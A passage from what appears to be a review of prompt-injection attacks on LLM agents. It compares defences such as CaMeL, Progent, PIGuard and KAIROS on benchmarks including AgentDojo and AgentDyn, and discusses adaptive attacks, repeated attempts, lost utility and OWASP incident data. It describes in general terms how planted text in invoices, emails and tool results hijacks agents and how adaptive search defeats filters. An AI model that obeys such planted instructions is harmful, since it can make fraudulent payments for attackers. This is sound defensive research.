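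In five rows AutoDojo did worse than the fixed attack. Its search starts from existing attacks but can't return any of them unchanged, because Ma and colleagues want to measure what the new text adds. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, so the higher figure in each row is the better guide to the risk. Both figures may still be too low. Another adaptive attack reached 83% against DataFilter, far above the 33.4% in the table. Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation only once and give no confidence intervals, so small differences between rows mean little.

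Ma also led the work on ROPE, so ROPE's good result needs independent confirmation. But two co-authors, Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, helped design PIGuard, whose score fell the most, so the team is less likely to have arranged the test to favour its own work.

The defenses often made the agent less able to complete its tasks. On every model, the agent failed roughly a quarter to a half of the tasks it could otherwise complete when it used PIGuard or Protect AI's filter. CaMeL had the best security record and the largest loss of utility on four of the five models. On GPT-4o-mini, Progent reduced utility by only 3.5 percentage points and ROPE by 7.1, which makes them the most attractive defenses in the table.

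With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time, so a fixed test on this model would have made any defence look excellent. AutoDojo raised the rate only to 1.8%, which is good evidence for building protection into the model itself. Adding CaMeL lowered the rate from 1.8% to 0.5%, but it also reduced the share of tasks Haiku completed from 70.2% to 40.4%, a large loss for a small gain in protection. However, AutoDojo's six rounds are a small search budget, and GPT-5 Mini also looked immune until Nasr and colleagues searched harder.

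When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo more rounds to attack PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, its success rate rose only modestly, from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. An attacker would not have needed much persistence, because most of the drop from PIGuard's perfect score came in the first two rounds. Giving AutoDojo the filter's internal scores lowered its success rate to 23.4%, because it concentrated on passing the filter and wrote text that the agent was less likely to follow.

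### How much the request leaves open

Ma and colleagues also sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the agent must learn from outside text to carry out the user's request. Some requests give the action and all its details, such as changing an address to one the user provides. Others name the action but require the agent to look up a detail, such as paying the bill in a file. The most open-ended requests don't specify the action, as when the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

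The looser the request, the more often attacks succeeded. With no defence on GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack worked in 43.3% of cases with fully specified requests, 63.9% with a missing detail and 87.5% with an open action. The strong filters seemed to remove most of this difference, but it returned when the attacker adapted:

| Filter (GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo) | Fully specified | A detail left open | The action left open |
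|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI's filter | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |

This makes sense because a planted request stands out when the user has asked for a payment to one named account, but is much harder for a filter to spot when the user has asked the agent to do whatever a document requires. The invoice assistant falls in the middle column, and a company could move it towards the left by having the user or a saved list supply the account number.

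For Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% in all three groups on the three models that Ma and colleagues discuss most. On many of the loosest tasks, Progent and DRIFT permit only tools that read data, so an attacker can't get the agent to change anything, but the agent also can't do some of the work the user wanted.

The evidence for the loosest group comes from only four user tasks and 24 attack cases. On DeepSeek v4 Flash, AutoDojo succeeded against Progent in five of the 24, well above the usual rate against Progent. One of AgentDyn's three suites didn't show the pattern.

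### An independent test of Progent

Controls outside the model have faced much less of this testing. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the agent fixes its plan before it reads the planted text, so their attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios they chose. They also note that such designs suit only some tasks. Their reason for leaving these designs out is fair, but their paper therefore contains no evidence that the designs survive an attack tailored to them. Five of the paper's authors, including Carlini, had helped to design CaMeL.

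Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using the first eight user tasks in each of AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Workspace suites. They ran the experiment three times. They also used Qwen2.5-7B to draft Progent's rules, whereas Progent's designers had used GPT-4o. For the adaptive attack, Narisetty and colleagues wrote a text aimed at the rule-drafting step, because it is the only part of Progent that depends on a language model.

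| | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean utility under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often than the fixed one. This agrees with the Progent paper, which reported success rates between 0.5% and 4.2% for its own adaptive attacks.

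Narisetty and colleagues are cautious about this result. They tried one handwritten attack on one weak model, and it may have failed because the wording meant to influence the rules also made the agent less likely to follow it. No attack in Workspace worked even without Progent, so Workspace adds nothing to the comparison. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the authors' company is building its own tools on the same principle. Progent also required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

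They suggest testing with two harder attacks, one that is gradient-based and one that uses only actions the rules already allow. The second seems more important because Progent's designers treated such attacks as out of scope.

AutoDojo provides some of the missing evidence. It attacked Progent, ROPE and CaMeL on several models and had little success. So far, the results favour controls that restrict what the agent can do over those that try to recognise hostile text, and the difference is large against low-budget attackers. But nobody has yet tested CaMeL or ROPE against the kind of sustained, well-funded attack that broke the filters.

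### How hard adaptive attacks are to mount

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* is more encouraging for defenders. It compares a gradient-based attack with a search run by a language model on 80 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and goals. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the search succeeded 45.2% of the time and the gradient-based attack 24.1%. Against GPT-5, the best attack succeeded only 4.7% of the time.

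Gradient-based attacks that had worked on Qwen3-4B also mostly failed against models from other developers. They succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker who can practise only on a free model is therefore at a disadvantage, but a criminal could pay for access to the same commercial assistant the victim uses and practise on that.

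Two further results are reasons to be cautious about low attack success rates. When the experimenters replaced the gradient's suggestions with random ones, the attack worked about as well. This suggests that the gradient method added little, so a defence that resists it may have resisted only a weak attack. The quality of the attacking model mattered far more. When GPT-5 Mini wrote a single attack to work across many tasks, it succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of attempts, compared with 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote the attack. Both models are now old, so an attacker today could probably do better, and a test result from a year ago may be out of date even if the defence hasn't changed.

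### One attempt, ten attempts and a hundred

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt, but an attacker can often try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, in coding tasks against an automated attacker that adapts to the model. The attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

If each attempt were independent, with the same 4.7% chance every time, the chance of at least one success would be much higher by the end:

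$$1-(1-0.047)^{10} \approx 0.38 \qquad\qquad 1-(1-0.047)^{100} \approx 0.99$$

The model did slightly better than this after ten attempts and far better after a hundred, probably because attacks succeed fairly easily in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. The 4.7% figure is the average over both. The first few attempts succeed in the easy scenarios, so later attempts are mostly made in the hard ones, where another try adds little.

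The figures closely match a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. This model gives expected success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Many other mixtures of scenarios would fit about as well, so the match doesn't show that 37% of the scenarios were truly safe. An adaptive attacker should also learn from failed attempts, which would raise the observed rates, so the differences between scenarios must have outweighed that effect.

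The experiments on GPT-5 show the same effect. One search method produced a separate attack for each pair of task and goal, and the other produced attacks meant to work on every pair. Their average success rates were almost identical, at 4.5% and 4.7%. Yet over repeated attempts, the first method succeeded at least once on about 14% of the pairs and the second on 30%. A defender could not have learned from the average alone how many of an agent's tasks were exposed.

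Which of these figures is more relevant to a company depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The 4.7% is roughly right for a criminal who emails one invoice to a firm's assistant, while the 63% is closer for one who can send a new invoice every day for three months. Limiting how much unsolicited text the assistant reads would reduce the number of attempts, though none of these experiments tested such a limit.

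### Changing the goal instead of the wording

A fixed test can also miss weaknesses because of the goals it gives its attackers. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *On Task, Off Track* that many tests ask the model to do something plainly unrelated to the user's request. A model might learn to refuse such instructions but still accept a small, harmful change to the user's task. Their example is an announcement that is correct except for the starting time.

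They built a benchmark around such goals, called NTBench, and ran it on seven models. It uses the same fixed attacks for every model and allows three attempts per case. On every model, attacks with these goals succeeded more often than conventional attacks. With Meta-SecAlign, conventional attacks succeeded in 3.2% of cases, attacks that sought an incorrect result in 36.7%, and attacks that sought a harmful one in 18.4%. The attacks exposed this weakness without being adapted to the defence. Choosing more realistic goals could therefore close some of the gap between fixed tests and real attackers with little effort.

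Fixed tests are more informative when a system fails them than when it passes. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long command-line tasks, with 56 prepared attack scenarios. A language model that judged the recordings counted 19.6% of attacks as successful on average, and simple automatic checks counted 15.4%. By the judge's count, the rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. An adaptive attacker could use any of these attacks unchanged, so the 41.9% rate is enough to show that the model is unsafe with untrusted text. The model with the 3.2% rate might be robust, or the prepared attacks might not suit it.

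Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on a subset of cases where attacks often succeeded. Stricter instructions in the prompt lowered the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while general-purpose safety classifiers lowered it only to about 44%. Nasr and colleagues found that prompts of this sort gave almost no protection to most models once the attacker could search for attacks that worked. A developer could reasonably add the stricter instructions, since they take little effort to add and stop attacks already in circulation, but the 14.3% rate would be a poor reason to let the agent make payments.

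## How much useful work the defences cost

A defence can reach an attack success rate of zero by stopping the agent from doing much at all, but few companies would choose such a defence. *CT0* (2026), which presents a model for cybersecurity work, gives a small example from AgentDojo. With a guard built from fixed text patterns, none of 64 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. One of the model-based guards let two attacks through but hardly affected ordinary work. When there was no attack, the agent completed 22 of 32 tasks with this guard and 23 without it.

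Some researchers combine the two measures. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, rank defences by "net resilient performance", which multiplies utility without an attack, $U_b$, by the share of attacks that fail:

$$\mathrm{NRP} = U_b \times (1 - \mathrm{ASR})$$

A single score that combines task completion with resistance to attacks correctly gives zero to an agent that does nothing. But it gives 50% both to an agent that completes every task and obeys half of all attacks and to one that completes half its tasks and obeys no attacks. Treating these two agents as equal might be acceptable for sorting photographs but not for paying invoices, so it is safer to keep the two rates separate and consider how much harm each kind of failure would do.

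### AgentDyn

AgentDojo understates how much useful work some defences prevent, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after it has started. In *AgentDyn*, a benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), every task requires this. It has 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects on GitHub and daily life, and 560 injection cases. Each task includes at least one harmless instruction from a third party that the agent has to follow, such as a request to confirm a purchase. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's.

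These are the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is a model in its own right.

| Defence | Utility without an attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
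| Protect AI's filter | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also scored zero on all three measures with the other three models in the paper's main comparison. Without an attack, the undefended agent completed 32 of the 60 tasks, DRIFT completed 18 and Progent completed four. The undefended agent scored higher than DRIFT on net resilient performance (33.2% against 29.8%), although it carried out the attacker's goal in more than a third of cases.

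Meta-SecAlign has the best combination of task completion and resistance to attack in the table. Its attack success rate of 9.0% is only slightly lower than the 11.9% for the undefended Llama model it comes from, but that model completed only 10% of the tasks and probably failed at many of the attackers' goals too. These were fixed attacks, however, and Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time.

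Hao Li, the paper's lead author, also led the work on DRIFT and PIGuard. Both defences do so badly on the benchmark that its designers are unlikely to have built it to favour them.

### Why plans fixed in advance fail

In one of AgentDyn's scenarios, a bank refuses a payment of more than $500 until the customer enters a one-time password that the bank has just emailed. The agent has to open the inbox, find the password and return to the payment. The user's request never mentioned email, so a program written from the request alone is unlikely to check the inbox. Tool Filter, which removes tools the request doesn't seem to need, tends to remove ones that later steps need. Progent can update its rules during a task, but with about 33 tools to choose from, its model often set the permissions wrongly, and the mistakes accumulated until the rules blocked almost every useful tool.

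A program could include a branch for each thing that might happen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026), Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues doubt that branches can solve the problem. When a programmer asks an agent to fix failing tests, each repair changes what fails next, and nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. An attacker may also be able to influence which branch the program takes. The paper's argument rests on examples, and it isn't independent of AgentDyn, since Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both papers.

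Filters fail for another reason. PIGuard and Protect AI's filter are designed to detect instructions from third parties, and the bank's message is one, so they can raise a false alarm. Prompt Guard 2 raises fewer false alarms, but when it detects an attack, it discards the whole tool result, including anything the agent needed. That explains why its utility fell from 60.0% to 20.8% under attack.

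AgentDyn is a stress test, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't predict how well it would do on typical work. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which rules out help that some defences rely on. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* makes this point about such comparisons in general.

The attacks rarely worked against newer models. With no defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 0.9% of the standard attacks and 3.0% of those written specially for AgentDyn's scenarios. Adding PIGuard cut the share of tasks it completed when not under attack from 71.7% to 13.3%. A persistent attacker might well have succeeded more than 3.0% of the time, but that is still a very large loss of useful work for protection against attacks that seldom succeed.

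### Text that goes missing

A defence can also introduce errors into work that the agent appears to complete. Suppose an assistant translating a supplier's email leaves out a sentence because it sounds like a command. The translation still reads well, and an ordinary injection test would count the omission as a success. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark designed to detect such errors.

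A conventional test might plant an instruction to reply with a particular word. If the model doesn't reply with that word, the tester can't tell whether it treated the planted text as data or skipped it. SecFid plants text that contains something the task needs. In one example, the user wants a list of the universities in a document, and the planted text asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California". A model that treats the question as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that skips it leaves Stanford out.

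SecFid has 1,168 examples in which a model must translate, edit, extract from or count items in text that contains planted instructions. Security is the share of cases in which the model doesn't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it doesn't leave that text out. Hermon and colleagues tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting, and none did very well on both measures. The SecAlign defence raised Llama 3.3 70B's security from 47.8% to 99.3% but lowered its fidelity from 96.5% to 71.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 74.0% for security and 83.2% for fidelity, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.2% and 67.7%.

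The fidelity score is kind to models that obey. A model that answers only "California" has failed to produce the list, but SecFid doesn't count the planted text as left out. It is more informative to look at how often the model actually treated the text as data. (An output can both obey the text and treat it as data, so the rows don't add up to 100%.)

| Model | Obeyed the text | Left it out | Treated it as data |
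|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| with SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| with ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| with DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| with SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

On this measure, SecAlign improved both models, even though their fidelity scores fell. DefensiveTokens, which adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt, made the smaller model nearly as secure as SecAlign did, so an attack success rate would hardly distinguish the two defences. But DefensiveTokens achieved this mainly by making the model skip the text.

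Hermon and colleagues also ran 252 tests in which the planted text sat in a tool result. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the attacker's tool call, and their fidelity ranged from 53.2% to 72.6%. Undefended Llama 3.3 70B did worse on both measures, with 72.2% security and 44.0% fidelity, so a better model can improve both. SecAlign again traded one for the other, raising the Llama model's security to 98.0% but lowering its fidelity to 31.7%.

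### Observed, not proved

The final version of *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* describes the trade-off as empirical and "not fixed", whereas an earlier abstract claimed that defences "inevitably impair" a model's handling of harmless text that resembles instructions. One of the paper's experiments supports the weaker claim. Hermon and colleagues further trained a SecAlign model to prefer treating planted text as data over skipping it, and skipping it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the training had not included, fidelity rose from 46.5% to 83.2%, while the model obeyed planted text less than 1% of the time.

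They do prove something narrower, about a system that can only keep or drop a suspicious passage. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the passage is hostile, $C_{\text{sec}}$ the cost of keeping a hostile one and $C_{\text{fid}}$ the cost of dropping a harmless one. Dropping the passage is cheaper on average when

$$\alpha > \frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}} + C_{\text{sec}}}$$

If letting a hostile line through could cost the invoice assistant's users 5,000 euros and dropping a harmless one costs 5 euros of a clerk's time, the assistant should drop any line with more than about a 0.1% chance of being hostile. If the costs were reversed, as they might be for a contract translation service, only lines with more than a 99.9% chance of being hostile should be dropped. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a note accompanying the paper, draws the same contrast between a translation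 service and an agent that moves money.

The proof shows that no single threshold suits every use. It doesn't cover systems with a third option, such as keeping the text but preventing it from influencing the agent's actions, as CaMeL and FIDES try to do.

### Narrow agents

Designers of fixed-plan defences can fairly object that AgentDyn tests tasks they had already accepted their defences would not handle. How much that matters depends on how many real tasks need replanning. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) sorted the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of errands on websites. It judged that a fixed program could do 81% of them, that the other 19% would also require calls to a language model to interpret text, and that none would need a new plan. The study ran no agents, so these are judgements about what should be possible.

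The share of tasks that need replanning is thus 0% in WebArena, 6% in AgentDojo and 100% in AgentDyn. These figures reflect the tasks each benchmark's designers chose and are not estimates of how often the tasks people give agents at work need replanning.

Chow, Zhu and colleagues have since built such an agent, called Baya (*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, 2026). It writes a complete program before it sees any content from the live website. Baya completed 77.8% of 581 WebArena tasks, compared with 66.7% for an ordinary agent that could use both a browser and the websites' APIs, and 55.1% for one with only a browser. No attack on WASP succeeded against Baya, while the ordinary agents obeyed 16.2% and 25.5% of attacks.

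Much of that advantage probably comes from preparation. The researchers examined each website by hand and documented everything an agent could do there, adding operations that the site's own interface lacked. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found a similar need with CaMeL, whose agents reached reasonable utility only after researchers had documented what every tool returns. CaMeL's planning model needs this documentation because it has to write code to read a tool's output before it has seen any. A company whose agent uses five tools can do this work once with modest effort, but the method is poorly suited to an agent that might visit any website.

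Baya was also slow, taking 327 seconds per task compared with 87 for the ordinary agent with both kinds of access. It isn't designed to stop an attacker from influencing a permitted step, such as choosing which product to buy. Its designers also accept that it can't carry out a request to do whatever an email says.

### Changing the plan during a run

Another reply is that a defence can let the plan change while limiting how outside text changes it. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks Progent's agent to carry out the to-do list in a colleague's email. The initial rules allow only a search for that email, but the list requires reading other emails and posting to Slack, so the agent can't finish unless somebody approves wider rules. Requests for such approval were rare on AgentDojo, where few tasks need replanning, and would presumably be more common on AgentDyn.

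*Kaer* (2026) instead limits the information the planner receives about a failure. The system starts with a minimal plan and revises it only when a step fails. The agent that attempted the step must choose the reason from a list fixed before deployment. In the bank example, the reason might be "verification required", and the planner could then add a step to fetch the password. A hostile message couldn't name a new payee through this report, though it might still cause the agent to report the wrong reason.

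KAIROS runs the agent in an isolated environment and holds back any doubtful action, such as a change to a file, while the agent continues with a provisional copy. A second language model releases or refuses the action later, when there is more evidence of its purpose. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o, Hempel and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1.7% and utility without an attack of 51.7%, close to the undefended agent's 53.3%. Under attack, utility fell to 37.1% because later steps often depended on actions that KAIROS was still holding.

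That result depends on the second model. When Hempel and colleagues had KAIROS refuse every doubtful action on AgentDojo, utility without an attack fell from 85.1% to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security. But the second model reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time, mostly on tasks where the user had told the agent to follow the instructions in a document.

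Other recent designs do much better on AgentDyn than the ones Li and colleagues tested. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that looks for injections, reports 48.3% utility and no successful attacks. ROPE lost ten percentage points on a weaker model. All these results come from the systems' own designers, who tested against fixed attacks, so the results are better evidence about utility than about security.

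There is less evidence that better models will reduce the utility lost with CaMeL's original design. It lost only seven points of utility in its designers' AgentDojo tests with o3. But when Hempel and colleagues ran it with nobody available to approve blocked calls, it completed 38.0% of the tasks with GPT-4.1, compared with 82.7% for the undefended agent. With the newer Qwen3.6-35B, it completed 40.4%, compared with 87.0% for the undefended agent. Progent lost less than five points with either model, but let more attacks through than CaMeL.

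### An invoice assistant and a general one

How much utility a company should give up depends on what it stands to lose. Let $v$ be the value of a completed task, $q$ the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, and $L$ the loss when an attack succeeds. If a defence lowers utility from $u_0$ to $u_1$ and the attack success rate from $s_0$ to $s_1$, it is worth having when

$$u_0 - u_1 < \frac{q\,(s_0 - s_1)\,L}{v}$$

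Suppose an assistant handles only invoices. Each one it completes saves 3 euros of a clerk's time, one invoice in 1,000 contains an attack, and a successful attack costs 5,000 euros. A defence that cuts attack success from 40% to 1% then justifies losing up to 65 percentage points of utility. Even CaMeL's loss of about 45 points with GPT-4.1 would be acceptable, because a clerk can handle the invoices that the assistant can't. In practice the loss should be smaller, since the steps for paying an invoice hardly vary and the company can keep its suppliers' account numbers on file.

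Now suppose a general assistant searches, drafts and organises but can't make payments, and a successful attack costs 200 euros on average. With the other figures unchanged, the same defence is worth using only if it lowers utility by no more than 2.6 points. KAIROS's loss on AgentDyn would be just about small enough, but DRIFT's loss of 23 points would be too large.

The hardest case is a general assistant that can also make payments. At the rates AgentDyn reports for GPT-4o, an assistant without defences would earn about 1.60 euros per task and lose 1.89 euros to attacks, so the company would be better off without it. With DRIFT, the assistant would be worth running, but it would complete fewer than a third of its tasks, and its users might soon switch the defence off.

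These sums depend heavily on guesses about $q$ and $L$, and an average is a poor guide to the risk of a single loss large enough to ruin a small firm. Still, they suggest dividing the work. If the general assistant passes bills to the invoice assistant and has no bank access of its own, the company can put the stricter defence on the narrow job, where it interferes least with useful work, and a lighter one on everything else.

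## What recorded incidents say about controls in use

Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often agents are attacked and how much harm a successful attack does. Records of past harm might help estimate both, and might also show which controls fail outside a test. OWASP used several thousand such records for its 2026 list of LLM risks. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it would not have made the top ten if risks had been ranked only by number of incidents.

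### What OWASP counted

Accounts of OWASP's analysis give two incident totals, 7,714 and 6,639. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort into categories. Invicti gives the same explanation. The ranking is therefore based on the 6,639 records and excludes the other 1,075, about 14% of the total.

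Some of these records are only loosely incidents. A vulnerability database mostly lists software flaws, whether or not anyone exploited them, while a database of harms lists things that went wrong. A total that combines the two is not a count of attacks.

OWASP based 75% of the ranking on the vote and 25% on incident data. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project's leads did not want "one noisy year of data" to outweigh practitioners' judgment. This weighting is reasonable for a new and untidy dataset, but it means the ranking still mostly reflects opinion.

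A made-up example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose each risk gets a score from 0 to 1 on the vote and another on the data. Prompt injection scores 1.0 and 0.1, and a rival risk scores 0.7 and 0.9. With OWASP's weights, injection comes first:

$$0.75 \times 1.0 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.775 \qquad\qquad 0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.75$$

With equal weights, the rival would win by 0.80 to 0.55.

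The practitioner vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, so it rose from ninth to seventh. Invicti gives the example of an engineer who spends three hours looking for a critical flaw that a coding assistant reported but that doesn't exist. An injection filter would not help here because there is no attacker. The vote and the data were much closer on excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third.

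Prompt injection could rank low and still account for hundreds of incidents. If OWASP put each record in only one category, at least ten categories had more records than injection, so injection had at most an eleventh of the 6,639, or about 600. The true number may be far smaller, but it can't be determined from the rank alone.

### Why the count might be low

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", meaning that the risk is large but defences are containing it. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the OWASP report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

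There are at least three other explanations. Victims may not notice or report attacks, the databases may file them under other headings, or attacks may be rare. Any of the four explanations could produce the same count. The table below illustrates this with invented figures. In each case, agents carry out a million tasks and ten injections end up in a public database.

| Explanation | Attacks attempted | Attacks that succeed | Successes reported | Reports labelled as injection |
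|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Under-reporting | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Misclassification | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Rarity | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The right response differs from row to row. A company might reasonably choose a lighter defence that interferes less with the agent's work if attacks are rare, but that choice could multiply successful attacks if strong defences explain the count. In the second and third rows, the harm is already ten times what one would infer from the public count.

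The test results give OWASP's explanation some support. The fixed attacks in public benchmarks rarely succeed against recent commercial models, so these models probably also resist much of the planted text that attackers send out in bulk. But the same defences did badly against attackers who adapted. Defences can therefore explain most of the low number of recorded incidents only if few attackers are adapting, or if something else, such as narrow permissions, prevents harm after the model has been fooled. The protection may not last if, as Wilson told ReversingLabs, attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them.

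OWASP's explanation also fits almost any result, because it attributes a low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, while a high count would have shown that injection does a lot of damage. Invicti tells readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working", which may be true, but the counts can't establish it.

Incidents are plausibly under-reported because a successful injection can look like ordinary activity. If the invoice assistant pays a criminal, the bank sees an authorised transfer. Few participants in Li, Dai and colleagues' experiment noticed that someone had manipulated their agent. Even a company that discovers an injection may have no duty to disclose it publicly.

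It is also plausible that incidents are rare. A criminal who wants a false invoice paid can still send it to a person, and agents with the power to pay are fairly new. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, another security company, told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or tools that performed a single step. Attackers had much less to gain from attacking those.

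### What people found when they read the records

Misclassification is the easiest explanation to check, because the records already exist. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check on security advisories from GitHub, where many programmers publish their code. Each advisory describes a flaw in a software package. They searched for terms associated with LLMs and found 295 advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026, affecting 133 packages. After removing packages unrelated to LLMs, they drew a random sample of 100 advisories. Two people read each advisory and assigned it one or more risks from OWASP's 2025 list.

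Of the sampled advisories, 44% involved supply-chain risks, 20% excessive agency and 18% prompt injection. Given the sample size, prompt injection's share of all such advisories is probably between 12% and 27%.

The two analyses are not directly comparable. OWASP's records include a database of harms, much of which may be misinformation, whereas Shifat and colleagues studied only open-source packages and allowed an advisory to have several labels. Even so, their result shows that the selection and labelling of records can greatly change injection's rank.

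Counting the advisories by their own labels would have missed most of this. GitHub's standard fields record the package, the affected versions, the severity and the type of coding error, but not whether a language model was involved. For example, one advisory for spacy-llm, a package for using LLMs to process text, is labelled as code injection. That label is correct, but it doesn't show that an attacker would reach the defect through the templates the package uses to build prompts, so a count by label would group the case with ordinary software bugs. OWASP's classifiers read the records themselves and may have avoided this mistake, but they couldn't recover details missing from the records.

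Labels also overlap, and 37% of the advisories in the sample fell under more than one of OWASP's risks, often a combination of prompt manipulation, careless handling of the model's output and too much authority to act. This makes it hard to separate attacks by outsiders from an agent's own errors, because OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. If planted text leads an agent to delete a customer database, the event counts as both injection and excessive agency. If the agent deletes the database because it misread its instructions, the event counts only as excessive agency. An analyst who gives each event one label could therefore count many injection attacks only as excessive agency.

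Shifat and colleagues found no kind of coding error unique to LLM systems. The most common errors were familiar ones, such as running text as code or as a system command without checking it, and loading untrusted data in an unsafe format. This is mildly encouraging for people who want to put protection in the surrounding software, because programmers know how to fix such errors. However, the finding depends partly on the use of advisories as the source. Maintainers publish these when their package has a defect they can describe and usually fix. If an agent with no faulty code follows instructions in a hostile email, there may be no package to write an advisory about.

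### Data that could separate the explanations

Successful attacks could be few because defences are strong or because few people try, and telling which requires a count of attempts as well as successes. Companies could look for attempts in their filters' logs, but if attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms will be false, so someone would have to check a sample by hand. Decoys would give cleaner evidence. A researcher could set up agents with weak defences, fake accounts and working email addresses, and record how often anyone tried to hijack them. If hardly anyone did over several months, it would look much more likely that attacks are rare, at least those sent in bulk. Decoys would reveal less about an attacker who picks one company and studies it.

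To measure under-reporting, researchers could compare the public databases with the private records of insurers and firms that investigate breaches. The comparison would still miss attacks nobody noticed. Reviewing a random sample of agents' sessions would catch some of those, but the sample might have to be very large, and the review would expose a lot of private correspondence. To measure misclassification, OWASP could have people label a random sample of its 7,714 records, including some it set aside for lack of detail.

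New EU reporting rules will help less than they might, because they govern products and not the way a company deploys an agent. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rules, which are part of the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about an actively exploited vulnerability and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Reports of active exploitation are more useful than lists of flaws because they show that an attacker has succeeded. But if the invoice assistant's software works as its maker intended and the company allowed it to pay anyone, the resulting fraud may not involve a reportable vulnerability.

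### From incidents to controls

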